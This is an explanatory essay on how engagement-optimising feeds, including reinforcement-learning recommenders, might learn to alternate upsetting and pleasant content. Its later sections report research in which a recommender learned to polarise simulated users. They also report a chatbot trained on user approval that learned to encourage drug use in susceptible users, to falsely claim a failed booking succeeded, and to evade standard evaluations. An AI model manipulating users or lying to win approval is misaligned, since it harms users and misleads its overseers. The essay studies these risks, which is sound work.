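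Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people can watch something for a long time and wish they hadn't. YouTube next began asking viewers in surveys to rate videos from one to five stars. Goodrow explained that only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Since few people answer, YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes a ranking system at YouTube that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers combine these predictions using weights they tune by hand.

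YouTube moved to watch time after discovering, with its earlier system already in use, that viewers were being disappointed. These accounts don't suggest that the company set out to produce any particular emotion. Habib and Nithyanand argue that watch time nonetheless repeats the old problem, because the system now learns people's emotional biases instead of their curiosity about misleading titles. Surveys would catch some of this, but a survey about one video is a poor measure of how a sequence affects someone. A viewer could give five stars to both a frightening report and the comedy sketch that follows it, and still feel worse from an evening of alternating between the two.

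### What TikTok has disclosed

The best public evidence of TikTok's objective is an internal document that Ben Smith of the New York Times described in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021) and that the company confirmed was authentic. It explains the score to non-technical employees with a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

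P is a probability, E an expected amount and V the value that the company assigns. The arithmetic is the same as X's, except that one term is a length of time. According to the document, the formula is meant to keep people in the app for longer and get them to come back. The document doesn't give the actual values, so outsiders can't tell from it how much an extra minute counts compared with a comment.

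According to the same document, someone who sees too many videos of one kind gets bored and closes the app, even if they like that kind. It suggests subtracting points from a video whose topic the user has already seen that day, or spreading similar videos out. The engineers noticed that an item's value depends on what came before it, but the rules they proposed concerned topics and authors, not moods.

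In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing a similar change for emotional reasons. It wanted to avoid recommending runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, break-ups and extreme dieting, which it thought might be harmless individually but harmful in clusters. If the change works by placing other videos between the sad ones, it lowers the feed's average sadness but may well raise its emotional volatility. A pattern of alternating sad and cheerful videos on TikTok might therefore be the result of a safety measure.

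### Why the measure and the goal separate

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. Part of the law follows from simple statistics.

In a simple model, a post's engagement is the sum of its value to the user and its pull, which is whatever else makes people respond, such as a cliffhanger or an irritating claim. If value and pull are independent, vary equally and follow bell curves, a post two units above average for engagement will typically be one unit above average for value and one for pull. A post four units above average for engagement will typically be two units above average for each. So the harder a system selects for engagement, the more engagement overstates the value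 of the posts it selects.

In this example the user still benefits, because the most engaging posts are also better than average. Optimisation makes the user worse off only if something else happens, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several possibilities in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The relation between engagement and quality may hold within the usual range and fail beyond it. For example, an hour of watching may suggest interest, while six hours may suggest that someone can't stop. People who know the measure may also try to raise it, as Facebook's publishers did.

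X has had to deal with the same problem. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user, Mick, describes his reading of the code that X released in late 2026. He found labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says it doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks a post with the reply label, but Mick couldn't confirm that this was already in force because one switch is missing from the public code. He also found that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps, so X was evidently still adjusting what it maximises.

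Sometimes the measure is wrong. Playtech's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste* reports that X had been counting the time people spent on videos twice on iPhones, so four seconds could count as eight. The system promoted bad videos because of these inflated figures, without anyone having decided that it should. Musk apologised and said that a fix should reduce the number of poor-quality videos in people's feeds.

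### When more engagement means less benefit

The economic model most directly relevant to this problem does not assume that people do what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2024) divides the user into two decision-makers, based on psychology's distinction between "system 1" and "system 2". The impulsive one continues if the next item is tempting, while the reflective one continues only if the next item is worth the time. The platform can observe how long the user stays, but not which of the two decided.

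In a simplified version with made-up numbers, each item takes one unit of the user's time. The first ten items in a session are worth three units each, and the rest are worth nothing. A fully reflective user leaves after ten items with a net gain of 20 units (30 of value minus 10 of time). Now suppose that after the tenth item, and after each later one, the impulsive self takes over with probability *p* and the user sees another item. This adds an average of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) worthless items to the session.

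| Chance of carrying on impulsively | Average items seen | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 59 | −29 |

Measured by engagement, the last row is nearly six times as good as the first. But it is so bad for the user that their reflective self, looking ahead, would do better never to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why changes to a platform might raise engagement steadily until people suddenly quit. In an experiment that ended before they quit, each change would look like an improvement.

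But engagement can also rise because the content has improved. If the first 15 items were worth three units each, a reflective user would stay longer and gain 30. Kleinberg and colleagues' main result is that the effect on the user depends on which features of the content the platform changes to raise engagement. A platform can't tell from session length alone whether the content got better or the temptation to continue got stronger.

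Emotional swings could raise either the value of an item or *p*. Alternation might make each item more enjoyable, as it seems to have done for the readers of reordered film scripts. Or it might just make stopping harder, because someone who has been upset wants one more item to recover.

### Could users teach the system what they want?

A user who knows about the temptation could try to train the system by refusing tempting items. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead such a user has to think for this to be worthwhile. In one of his examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Their reflective self chooses whether to press play, and their impulsive self determines how long they listen. They listen longer to the singer's songs, so the system tends to offer those.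 By refusing a song, the user gives the system information about themselves but gives up the pleasure of listening to it.

Let *r*(calm) and *r*(singer) be the benefits of the two kinds of music. When other listeners' habits have led the system to offer the singer by default, Shirali finds that it pays to refuse only if

horizon > *r*(calm) ÷ [*r*(calm) − *r*(singer)]

The horizon is roughly how many future recommendations the user takes into account. More exactly, it is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is how much the user values a benefit one step later relative to the same benefit now. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the horizon has to exceed 10 ÷ (10 − 8) = 5 for refusing the singer to be worthwhile. If the singer is worth 9.5, it has to exceed 20, because a smaller improvement takes longer to make up for what the user loses by refusing. Users with shorter horizons do best, by their own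 valuation, to accept whatever the system offers, and the system then learns that they like it.

A button that takes a little effort to press can help. Pressing it shows the system that the user's objection is serious, so the user doesn't have to refuse every song to make the point. Suppose the effort of pressing it equals one unit of benefit, and the singer's songs keep the person listening twice as long as calm music does. With benefits of 10 and 8, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The user now presses the button each time the singer comes up and plays the song a little less than half the time. "Not interested" buttons are similar, if the platform gives them enough weight.

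Shirali's results are mathematical and depend on strong assumptions: users know exactly what each item is worth to them, the system starts with an accurate description of how each type of user behaves, and a user's interests stay fixed throughout a session. The last assumption excludes changes of mood, so the system in this model gains nothing by alternating content to affect what the user wants next. In practice, users would find it harder to refuse what they dislike. Refusing one singer is fairly simple, but a person who dislikes being moved between cheerful and upsetting videos may not object to any single video they could refuse.

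### The case for engagement

Platforms reply that people's behaviour is evidence of what they value. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) claims that Facebook's ranking systems have become "remarkably good" at working out people's interests from what they like, comment on and watch. Meta is describing its own product, but the point is sound. Someone who watches cooking videos to the end every day almost certainly likes cooking, and few people would want to fill in a form about every video. Habib and Nithyanand note that early recommender systems asked people to choose their topics, but this had limited success because people find it hard to describe their preferences accurately.

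Meta also announced new tools that let Facebook users write what they want to see more or less of, and the recommendations change within the same session. Typing a request takes some effort, so it is the kind of signal Shirali recommends. It can also express wishes that are hard to infer from viewing, such as not wanting upsetting news late at night. How much difference a request makes depends on how the system weighs it against thousands of behavioural signals when they conflict, which Meta doesn't explain in its announcement.

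## How can a system that only predicts the next response learn to alternate emotions?

The behavioural records that platforms collect could lead a system to alternate pleasant and upsetting items without any planning. A myopic ranker, which chooses each item only for that item's expected engagement, is enough. If people watch an item for longer when it changes the mood, this ranker will keep changing the mood.

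### Forty items

Suppose a feed contains only pleasant and upsetting items. A user watches the first item for 1.0 minute, then watches each later item for 1.0 minute if it is the same kind as the previous one and 1.4 minutes if it is the other kind. These numbers are invented, and the gap between them is far larger than research on reading and viewing would justify.

| Order of 40 items | Switches | Minutes watched |
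|---|---|---|
| 20 pleasant, then 20 upsetting | 1 | 40.4 |
| Each item chosen by coin toss | 19.5 on average | 47.8 on average |
| Strict alternation | 39 | 55.6 |

The alternating feed holds the user for 38% longer than the feed in two blocks, with exactly the same items.

A model can't learn to alternate emotions if its only input is the item itself. In randomly ordered data, half of the pleasant items follow another pleasant item and get 1.0 minute, while the other half follow an upsetting one and get 1.4. Pleasant items therefore average about 1.2 minutes, and so do upsetting items. The model predicts 1.2 minutes for every item and learns nothing about order.

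If the mix is uneven, the same model learns something misleading. Suppose 80% of the items are pleasant, still in random order. Most upsetting items then follow a pleasant one, so they average 1.32 minutes against 1.08 for pleasant items. The ranker will start to show one upsetting item after another, and the user will watch each for only 1.0 minute. In that feed, the few pleasant items will have the higher average, so retraining will make the ranker favour them instead. Until then, the user would appear to prefer upsetting items, although they respond only to the contrast between consecutive items.

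Now add the valence of the previous item to the inputs, scoring pleasant as +1 and upsetting as −1. One formula fits all the data:

predicted minutes = 1.2 − 0.2 × (previous valence × next valence)

The product is +1 for a repeat and −1 for a switch, so the prediction is 1.0 for a repeat and 1.4 for a switch. Picking the best next item now produces strict alternation and the full 55.6 minutes. Looking further ahead would not improve the result, because in this model the best immediate choice never makes a later one worse.

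If the formula had a plus sign instead of a minus, it would favour repetition, and some real data fit that version. According to *Session-aware Linear Item-Item Models for Session-based Recommendation* (2021), the items in a session often share a topic, and the last item is often the best predictor of the next. A model that takes history as an input can learn contrast or continuity, depending on which people respond to.

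### What the history has to contain

A model can take a user's whole history as input and still not detect whether the last item was pleasant or upsetting, if that history is reduced to a summary. After 20 pleasant and 20 upsetting items, for example, the average valence is zero, whatever the order. In the Meta paper *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai, Liao and colleagues explain that established industrial systems use many such summaries, such as how often a user has clicked on items about a given topic. Some of these summaries give less weight to older events. If the weight halves with each new item, the last item outweighs all the earlier ones together, so even a simple counter could reveal its valence, but it usually couldn't if the weight falls by only 1% per item.

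Newer systems keep the sequence itself. *EASformer* (2026) describes several steps in this direction. A model called DIN related a user's past interests to the item being considered. SASRec applied self-attention, which is also used in language models, to the sequence of items. TransAct used transformers, the standard architecture of language models, to process recent actions in real time.

Meta's model, HSTU, is a modified transformer. Its input for ranking is one long sequence in which items and responses take turns, and it predicts the response to the next item:

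P(next response | item 1, response 1, item 2, response 2, …, next item)

Skipping an item, liking it and watching it to the end all count as responses. Attention compares entries in this sequence by multiplying the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent them, and the results determine how much each earlier entry affects the prediction. This kind of model can therefore easily represent a term such as "previous valence × next valence".

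Meta's tests suggest that order and timing help predict what people will do. When Zhai and colleagues removed the part of HSTU that encodes position and time, its prediction error rose by 0.0043 for the main engagement measure and 0.0055 for the main consumption measure. They regard a change of 0.001 as significant. In live tests, their full ranking system raised the engagement measure by 12.4% compared with the previous system. These results don't show what the model learned from the order, which might just as easily be a passing interest in football as a change of mood.

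Such models use detailed records. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), which presents a successor to HSTU, describes a history of items, actions such as likes, comments and completed videos, and the time of each. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) applies HSTU to music listening and explains that HSTU's attention accounts for the time between events. This could matter a great deal for emotional contrast, since an upsetting video probably affects a viewer's response to the next one more after ten seconds than after a night's sleep.

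Some histories may leave out the last item the user saw. X describes its model's input as the user's engagement history, meaning what they liked, replied to, shared and so on. If that excludes posts the user scrolled past, the last post in the history could be one they engaged with half an hour ago, and the model would have no record of the mood of the posts they had seen since.

### When several items load at once

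In the 40-item example, the ranker chooses each item after the user responds to the previous one. But many feeds load several items together, and the ranking model whose code X released in January (X, 2026) scores each of those items independently of the others.

If the last item in the history was pleasant, the system predicts 1.4 minutes for every upsetting candidate and 1.0 for every pleasant one. The whole next batch is therefore upsetting, and the batch after that is pleasant.

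| Items per batch | Resulting pattern | Minutes over 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict alternation | 55.6 |
| 2 | Pairs | 47.6 |
| 10 | Blocks of ten | 41.2 |

Even with batches of two, the ranker does slightly worse than chance. It has learned the effect correctly but applies it to every item in the batch, when only the first can benefit. A written rule like X's, which separates similar posts, could restore the alternation.

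Other designs account for neighbouring items. *CAViaR* (2023) describes a ranker for Facebook videos that, like X's, scored each video without considering the ones above it, and proposes including those videos in the calculation. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learns how the choices in a list depend on one another, though its developers were still working on it offline.

*OneRec* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, generates a whole list of videos for a session. It is a generative recommender, which means it treats recommendation as continuing a sequence, much as a language model continues a text. OneRec learns from sessions that meet criteria such as at least five videos watched and a total watching time above some threshold. This selection could teach it to alternate emotions by imitation. If 30% of alternating sessions met the criteria and only 20%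 of others did, and both were equally common to begin with, alternating sessions would make up 60% of the training examples. The model would reproduce their order without estimating the effect of a switch.

Some evidence suggests that order matters on TikTok. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) randomly removed videos from the app's recommended sequence. Removing 5% made no difference to engagement, but removing 30% lowered it. Random removal shouldn't make the remaining videos worse on average, so the loss probably came from disrupting the sequence. The researchers infer that TikTok builds a medium-term or long-term "continuity" between videos that often look unrelated. This is evidence of sequencing in general, not of alternating emotions, and continuity sounds more like the opposite of alternation.

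### Emotion without labels

The 40-item example supplied the model with each item's valence. A real system can find hidden attributes in behaviour instead, as matrix factorisation does. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, write such a model with a vector *p* for the user and a vector *q* for the item. The user's liking for the item, which platforms estimate from ratings or watching time, is

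p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_d q_d

A sequence model can also learn from how people respond after seeing an item. Suppose people tend to watch a cheerful clip for longer than usual just after a clip of a car crash. Training can reduce the model's prediction errors by giving the crash clip a vector similar to those of other clips with the same after-effect. Many of those clips will be upsetting, so the vectors would then contain something like valence, learned from its effect on the next response.

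Other data can help to tell moods apart. A post that makes people angry may have many replies relative to its likes. Facebook's reaction buttons indicate emotions more directly, and the words in comments give further clues. X's May release attaches engagement counts to candidate posts and includes software that turns content into vectors, but it is unclear from the accompanying notes whether the ranking model uses either.

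Users' behaviour seems to be more informative than an item's content. When Zhai and colleagues tested models that retrieve candidates, a version limited to content features included the right item among its top 100 suggestions 11.6% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a version that used only users' interactions. A system may therefore learn how people react to a video far better from their interactions than from the video itself.

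New items have no such record, so some generative recommenders give each item a short code based on its content. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) gives the example of TIGER, whose codes let the model apply what it has learned about one item to similar ones. If the codes reflect tone, the model could use the after-effects of older crash videos to predict those of a new one.

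The attribute that a model finds this way needn't match valence as psychologists define it. The model might group frightening clips with thrilling ones because both leave people alert, and put sad clips in another group. The feed could then alternate regularly between these groups but look irregular to someone who labelled each clip as pleasant or unpleasant.

### A simulated feed that became more anxious

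Berger, Moe and Schweidel ended their study of what keeps people reading with a simulation of how a recommendation algorithm might respond. They simulated 10,000 users. In *Linguistic Drivers of Content Consumption*, the probability that a user engages with an article depends on the sum

b₀ + b₁ × TOPIC + b₂ × ANXIETY

TOPIC is 1 if the article has that topic, and ANXIETY is 1 if it provokes anxiety; otherwise each is 0. The three *b* values vary between users and represent a user's general tendency to engage, interest in the topic and response to material that provokes anxiety. In the first scenario, all three follow bell curves centred on zero, so as many users dislike anxiety-provoking articles as like them.

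The researchers compared two algorithms that both began with random articles. The first repeated the topic if the user engaged and otherwise switched to the other topic. The second repeated both the topic and the anxiety level of the previous article if the user had engaged with it. After ten rounds, the first algorithm engaged 52% of users and the second 54%. Anxious articles made up 52% of those the second algorithm served, barely more than at the start.

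The researchers then raised the average response to anxiety from 0 to 1 to reflect their finding that anxious language keeps people reading. After ten rounds, the second algorithm engaged 64% of users, and 63% of the articles it served were anxious. The researchers again report 50% engagement in the first round, but that looks too low. Their formula implies about 59% even for random articles when users are drawn to anxious ones, so the algorithm probably added about five percentage points, not 14.

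The feed became more anxious because users preferred anxious articles, which is selection for emotional content. Alternating emotions could not have increased engagement, because the formula has no term for the previous article. A user is just as likely to engage with an anxious article after a calm one as after ten anxious ones. Testing alternation would require a fourth term that is 1 when the emotion changes from the previous article and 0 when it doesn't.

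The algorithm probably made emotional changes less frequent. If it switched emotion only after a user ignored an article, as the topic rule does, at 64% engagement it would switch 36% of the time, compared with 50% for random articles. It also followed a fixed rule rather than learning one. The simulation usefully demonstrates that simply repeating what works can change the tone of a feed. The researchers leave open whether reading one article affects how people read the next.

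### From the feed back to the data

Like ByteDance's system, HSTU trains on examples as they arrive. Zhai and colleagues suggest producing these examples at the end of each request or session. A user's response to a change of mood in the morning could therefore affect what other users see later that day.

Ranking can strengthen a weak effect. Suppose candidates also differ in how interesting they are, and this shifts their predicted watching times by amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a minute. The table gives the approximate chance that the top item switches valence when half the candidates would.

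| Extra watching time from a switch | 2 candidates | 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 minutes | 71% | 92% |
| 0.02 minutes | 51% | 53% |

With more candidates, the best pleasant item and the best upsetting one are likely to be about equally interesting, so contrast more often determines which one ranks first. But the effect size in the second row is closer to the small effects found in research on articles. At that size, a myopic ranker would switch 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and few users would notice.

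A system can learn the effect of an order only if it has tried that order. A little random exploration can reveal the effect of one switch, but it will hardly ever reveal a longer pattern. For example, if a ranker wrongly favours repetition and fills one slot in 20 at random, about one item in 40 will switch valence, which gives 25,000 switches per million items. That is enough to detect even the 0.02-minute effect if individual watching times have a standard deviation of one minute. But if people respond only after five switches in a row, the ranker will rarely see the effect, because five particular items in a row will all be switches only about once in 100 million tries.

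A model can also draw false conclusions from feeds that were not randomised. People may see more varied posts on relaxed evenings, when they would watch anything for longer, and the model could wrongly attribute the longer viewing to the variety. Dean and Morgenstern cite research showing that a recommender which ignores how its own choices shaped the data can make wrong estimates and then reinforce them. If the ranker responds by alternating emotions at all hours, the next round of data may correct the mistake, provided the system still shows enough unvaried sequences for comparison.

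The loop can also work against alternation. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people grow to like an item more if they already like it a little. If a user's liking for an item starts at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and each viewing has a strength of 0.1, it reaches about 0.83 after ten viewings. A system that maximises liking could therefore keep repeating the item. But if the user gets bored, repetition lowers the response, and the data begin to favour a change of subject, though not necessarily of mood.

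Differences between users are harder to handle than noise. If half of all users watch for 0.4 minutes longer after a switch and the other half for 0.4 minutes less, the average effect is zero, and a model that treats everyone alike will detect no effect. A history that includes users' responses can help to tell the two groups apart. With 50 switches and 50 repeats from one person, and the same variation in watching times as before, the 0.4-minute effect would be twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence. Equally strong evidence for an effect of 0.02 minutes would require 40,000 items, nearly five times the longest sequence that Zhai and colleagues tested. To personalise an effect that small, a system would have to use data from similar users, which works only if people who respond to emotional swings also resemble one another in other ways that the platform records.

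## What changes when the system is rewarded for later engagement?

A myopic ranker will alternate emotions only if each item that changes the mood also gets more attention than the alternatives. Upsetting items may not, since sad language made people more likely to stop reading in the data that Berger, Moe and Schweidel analysed. Suppose a sad video gets less watching time than a cheerful one would, but makes the next, cheerful video more enjoyable. A myopic ranker will never show the sad video, even if the pair would hold the user for longer than two cheerful ones. Long-horizon optimisation can find such a pair because it also rewards each choice for the engagement that follows.

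### The feed as a series of decisions

Engineers often use reinforcement learning to reward a system for later engagement. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes the standard way to set up a feed as a reinforcement learning problem with five parts.

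| Term | In a feed |
|---|---|
| State | What the system has on record about the user, mostly recent responses |
| Action | The item or batch of items it shows next |
| Reward | A number computed from the response, such as minutes watched or 1 for a click |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each new state is after an action |
| Discount factor, γ | How much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now |

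The state is only a record, so it can miss what matters about a person. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the photographs. The system has the same record for both, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The record doesn't show a user's mood either.

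The system looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, defines as

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current item and r₁ the reward for the next. If γ is 0, only the current item counts and the system is myopic. If γ is 0.95, a minute of watching ten items from now counts as about 0.6 of a minute, and the horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), is roughly 20 items.

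Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. After each response it moves that estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q available in the new state)

If pleasant items get unusually high engagement after an upsetting one, the system learns to assign a higher value to the state that follows an upsetting item. Credit for the later engagement passes back to the earlier choice, so showing an upsetting item also gains value. The system can learn this without an explanation of why the pattern occurs.

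### When a worse item pays off

Suppose a user always watches an upsetting item for 0.7 minutes. The user watches a pleasant item for 1.0 minute if it follows another pleasant item and for 1.8 minutes if it follows an upsetting one. These numbers are invented, like those in the 40-item example.

A myopic ranker, which maximises only the time spent on the next item, always shows pleasant items. A pleasant item holds the user for 1.0 minute after another pleasant item and 1.8 minutes after an unpleasant one, while an unpleasant item holds them for only 0.7 minutes. The myopic ranker therefore averages 1.0 minute per item. Strictly alternating unpleasant and pleasant items averages 1.25 minutes, so over 40 items it would hold the user for 50 minutes instead of 40.

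Whether a system prefers alternation depends on γ. If the last item was pleasant, showing an upsetting one now costs 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 minutes. It raises the time spent on the next pleasant item from 1.0 to 1.8, a gain of 0.8 minutes one step later. After those two items, the last one is pleasant again, so the system is back where it would have been anyway. The upsetting item therefore pays if

0.8γ > 0.3, or γ > 0.375

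A system arrives at this strategy once it gives the next item a little over a third of the weight of the current one, which amounts to a planning horizon of only 1.6 items.

Although the threshold is low, the strategy is hard to learn from data. At γ = 0.95, the expected return is 24.7 minutes if the system starts alternating now and 24.5 minutes if it shows one more pleasant item first. Training has to detect this difference of about 1% between two totals that each depend on dozens of unpredictable responses. If the training data came from a myopic ranker that always showed pleasant items, it would also contain no examples of alternation.

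### Users who leave

So far, upsetting items have cost the platform nothing beyond 0.3 minutes each. Suppose instead that each one has a probability *q* of making the user leave for good, and that pleasant items never do. The return from alternating, V, is then

V = 0.7 + γ(1 − q)(1.8 + γV)

A feed of only pleasant items has a return of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 20 minutes at γ = 0.95. Alternation matches this when V = 20, so 0.7 + 19.76(1 − q) = 20 and q is about 0.023. If more than about 2.3% of upsetting items drive the user away, alternation has a lower return than the pleasant feed.

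| γ | Rough horizon in items | Highest departure rate at which alternation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 1.6 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.1% |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 9.3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

A longer horizon can discourage the strategy as well as produce it. With a horizon of about three items, the system takes the benefit to the next item into account but hardly any of the viewing it loses when a user leaves. As the horizon gets longer, the system counts more of that lost viewing. At a horizon of 10,000 items, alternation would no longer increase total engagement if even one upsetting item in 20,000 drove a user away. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform where a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. At that rate, 10,000 items would take only 25 days.

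Rewarding later engagement protects users only from harm that makes them leave. The system loses no reward when users feel worse but keep scrolling, and it loses much less when people close the app in disgust and return the next day than when they delete it.

### Changing people to make them easier to please

The best-known argument about long-horizon recommenders concerns lasting changes in people, not passing moods. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system designed to maximise clicks can succeed by changing its users so that their clicks become more predictable. If a reader clicks on half the articles from every source, the system can get clicks on only half of what it shows. It can get more from a reader who clicks on nine in ten articles from one source, by showing articles from that source. If certain articles can turn the first kind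 of reader into the second, a system rewarded for later clicks may learn to show them. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a reader who predictably never clicks earns the system no reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering and tested it in a simulation. A recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on each source. For example, the "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation also includes an effect based on a 2018 study of social media users, in which people who saw opposing political views moved further towards their own side. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a simulated user more likely to click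 on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%.

The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, choosing a random user for each run. For left-wing users, it learned to spend most of the first quarter of the session testing their tastes with centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. By the second half they had moved further left, and it showed them mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it showed them what they liked. The recommender followed the same three phases with users it hadn't been trained on.

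A rough calculation shows how sacrificing early clicks could increase the total. Showing the "strong left" user right-wing articles for a quarter of the session loses about 2 clicks. If this raised the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to the 75% limit, the second half would gain about 5 clicks. But a simple policy that showed random articles for the first third of the session, then articles from whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards overall. The learned policy therefore shifted people's politics for little or no extra engagement. Q-learning still arrived at this policy in every repeat of the training.

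Kasirzadeh and Evans count a policy as exploiting user tampering when, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences. Emotional alternation would meet a similar definition based on mood instead of preferences, because the system in the example above would never show an upsetting item if a pleasant one earned 1.0 minute regardless of what came before it.

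Mood should also be easier to exploit than opinion, if the effect is real. Polarising a simulated user took several articles, and the recommender was rewarded only afterwards, whereas in the mood example the reward comes with the next item.

The simulation shows that Q-learning can find a strategy of this kind when the researchers have made one available, but it cannot show that such a strategy exists for real users. Sparr's follow-up study is further from accidental learning, because he rewarded some of his simulated recommenders for polarising or depolarising users. He was asking whether someone could deliberately manipulate people's opinions.

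### Chatbots trained on approval

The closest demonstration in a trained model of realistic complexity comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on conversations that simulated users had marked as good or bad. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, but in one of the four settings their feedback came from GPT-4o-mini, another language model.

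The chatbot learned to give harmful or dishonest responses when those users rewarded them. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. In another setting, it had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The user couldn't see the failure and rated the chatbot lower for mentioning it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. After the researchers added a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot lied less but learned to talk users out of booking.

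Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. The effect remained in a version that didn't describe these users as gullible. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored much the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. If only some people watch more after an emotional swing, as the podcast and script experiments suggest, a personalised feed might likewise alternate emotions for those people and hardly at all for others, a pattern that an average over all users could hide.

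This is better evidence of what a system can learn in training than of what happens over long horizons. Conversations lasted one or two turns. In exploratory experiments with up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, but their results don't show this. They also designed their simulated users to give the harmful feedback, although they argue that a small minority of real users plausibly would too.

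### Which platforms look ahead?

Russell's argument requires a system that credits items for later clicks, and most recommender systems apparently did not do this when he wrote. Four years later, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) still described current systems as predicting either the immediate response to one item or the combined responses to one list. Such a system may well change its users, since anything people watch can change them. But if a change leads to more clicks a week later, training does not credit the item that caused it.

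One exception was a YouTube recommender that Google researchers led by Minmin Chen described in 2019. They trained it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a choice more likely if a high return followed it. A platform can't try an untrained policy on its users, so the new policy has to learn from records of what an older one showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a simulation in which ten items have rewards from 1 to 10 and the old policy shows the worst items most often. A learner that ignores this bias ends up favouring the middle items, while one that corrects for it finds the best.

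The correction gives more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often than the old one did. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) gives the usual formula for sequences, which divides the new policy's probability of each choice by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios across all the steps. The resulting weights can become very large. Suppose the old policy chose between pleasant and upsetting items by coin toss and the new one strictly alternates them. Each logged choice that matches the new policy has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so a run of ten matching choices has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Only about one in 1,024 logged runs of that length matches, and the estimate depends entirely on those few.

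*RecoMind* (2025) instead trains the policy on simulated users, because experimenting on real ones can spoil their experience. A policy trained this way can exploit only the effects that the simulator includes. If simulated users' moods never carry over from one item to the next, alternating emotions will earn the policy no extra reward, even if real people's moods do carry over.

The most fully documented long-horizon system in commercial use is at Kuaishou, the company that developed OneRec. Cai and colleagues rewarded it for bringing people back sooner. Each time the app requests six more videos, the system chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, one each for predicted watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to an author's page. It then shows the user the six videos with the highest weighted scores. When the user leaves, the system records how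 long they stay away. Training aims to minimise the total of these gaps, and also rewards watch time and interactions during the session.

The discount factor γ sets how much weight the system gives to later rewards. It is 0.95 from one session to the next but 1 within a session, because the reward for returning arrives only at the session's end. If γ were 0.95 at every request, a choice made 50 requests before the user left would receive less than 8% of the credit it receives when γ is 1.

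Over more than 100 days of live use, people in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often than people whose ranking weights came from a standard automated search, and the number of daily users rose by 0.2%. These effects are large for a mature platform, where Cai and colleagues regard a 0.1% change in daily users as significant. The live comparison changed several things at once, so their test on a simulator built from platform data isolates the effect of the horizon better. In the simulator, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 in a stripped-down version of the system shortened the average return time from 2.00 days to 1.96.

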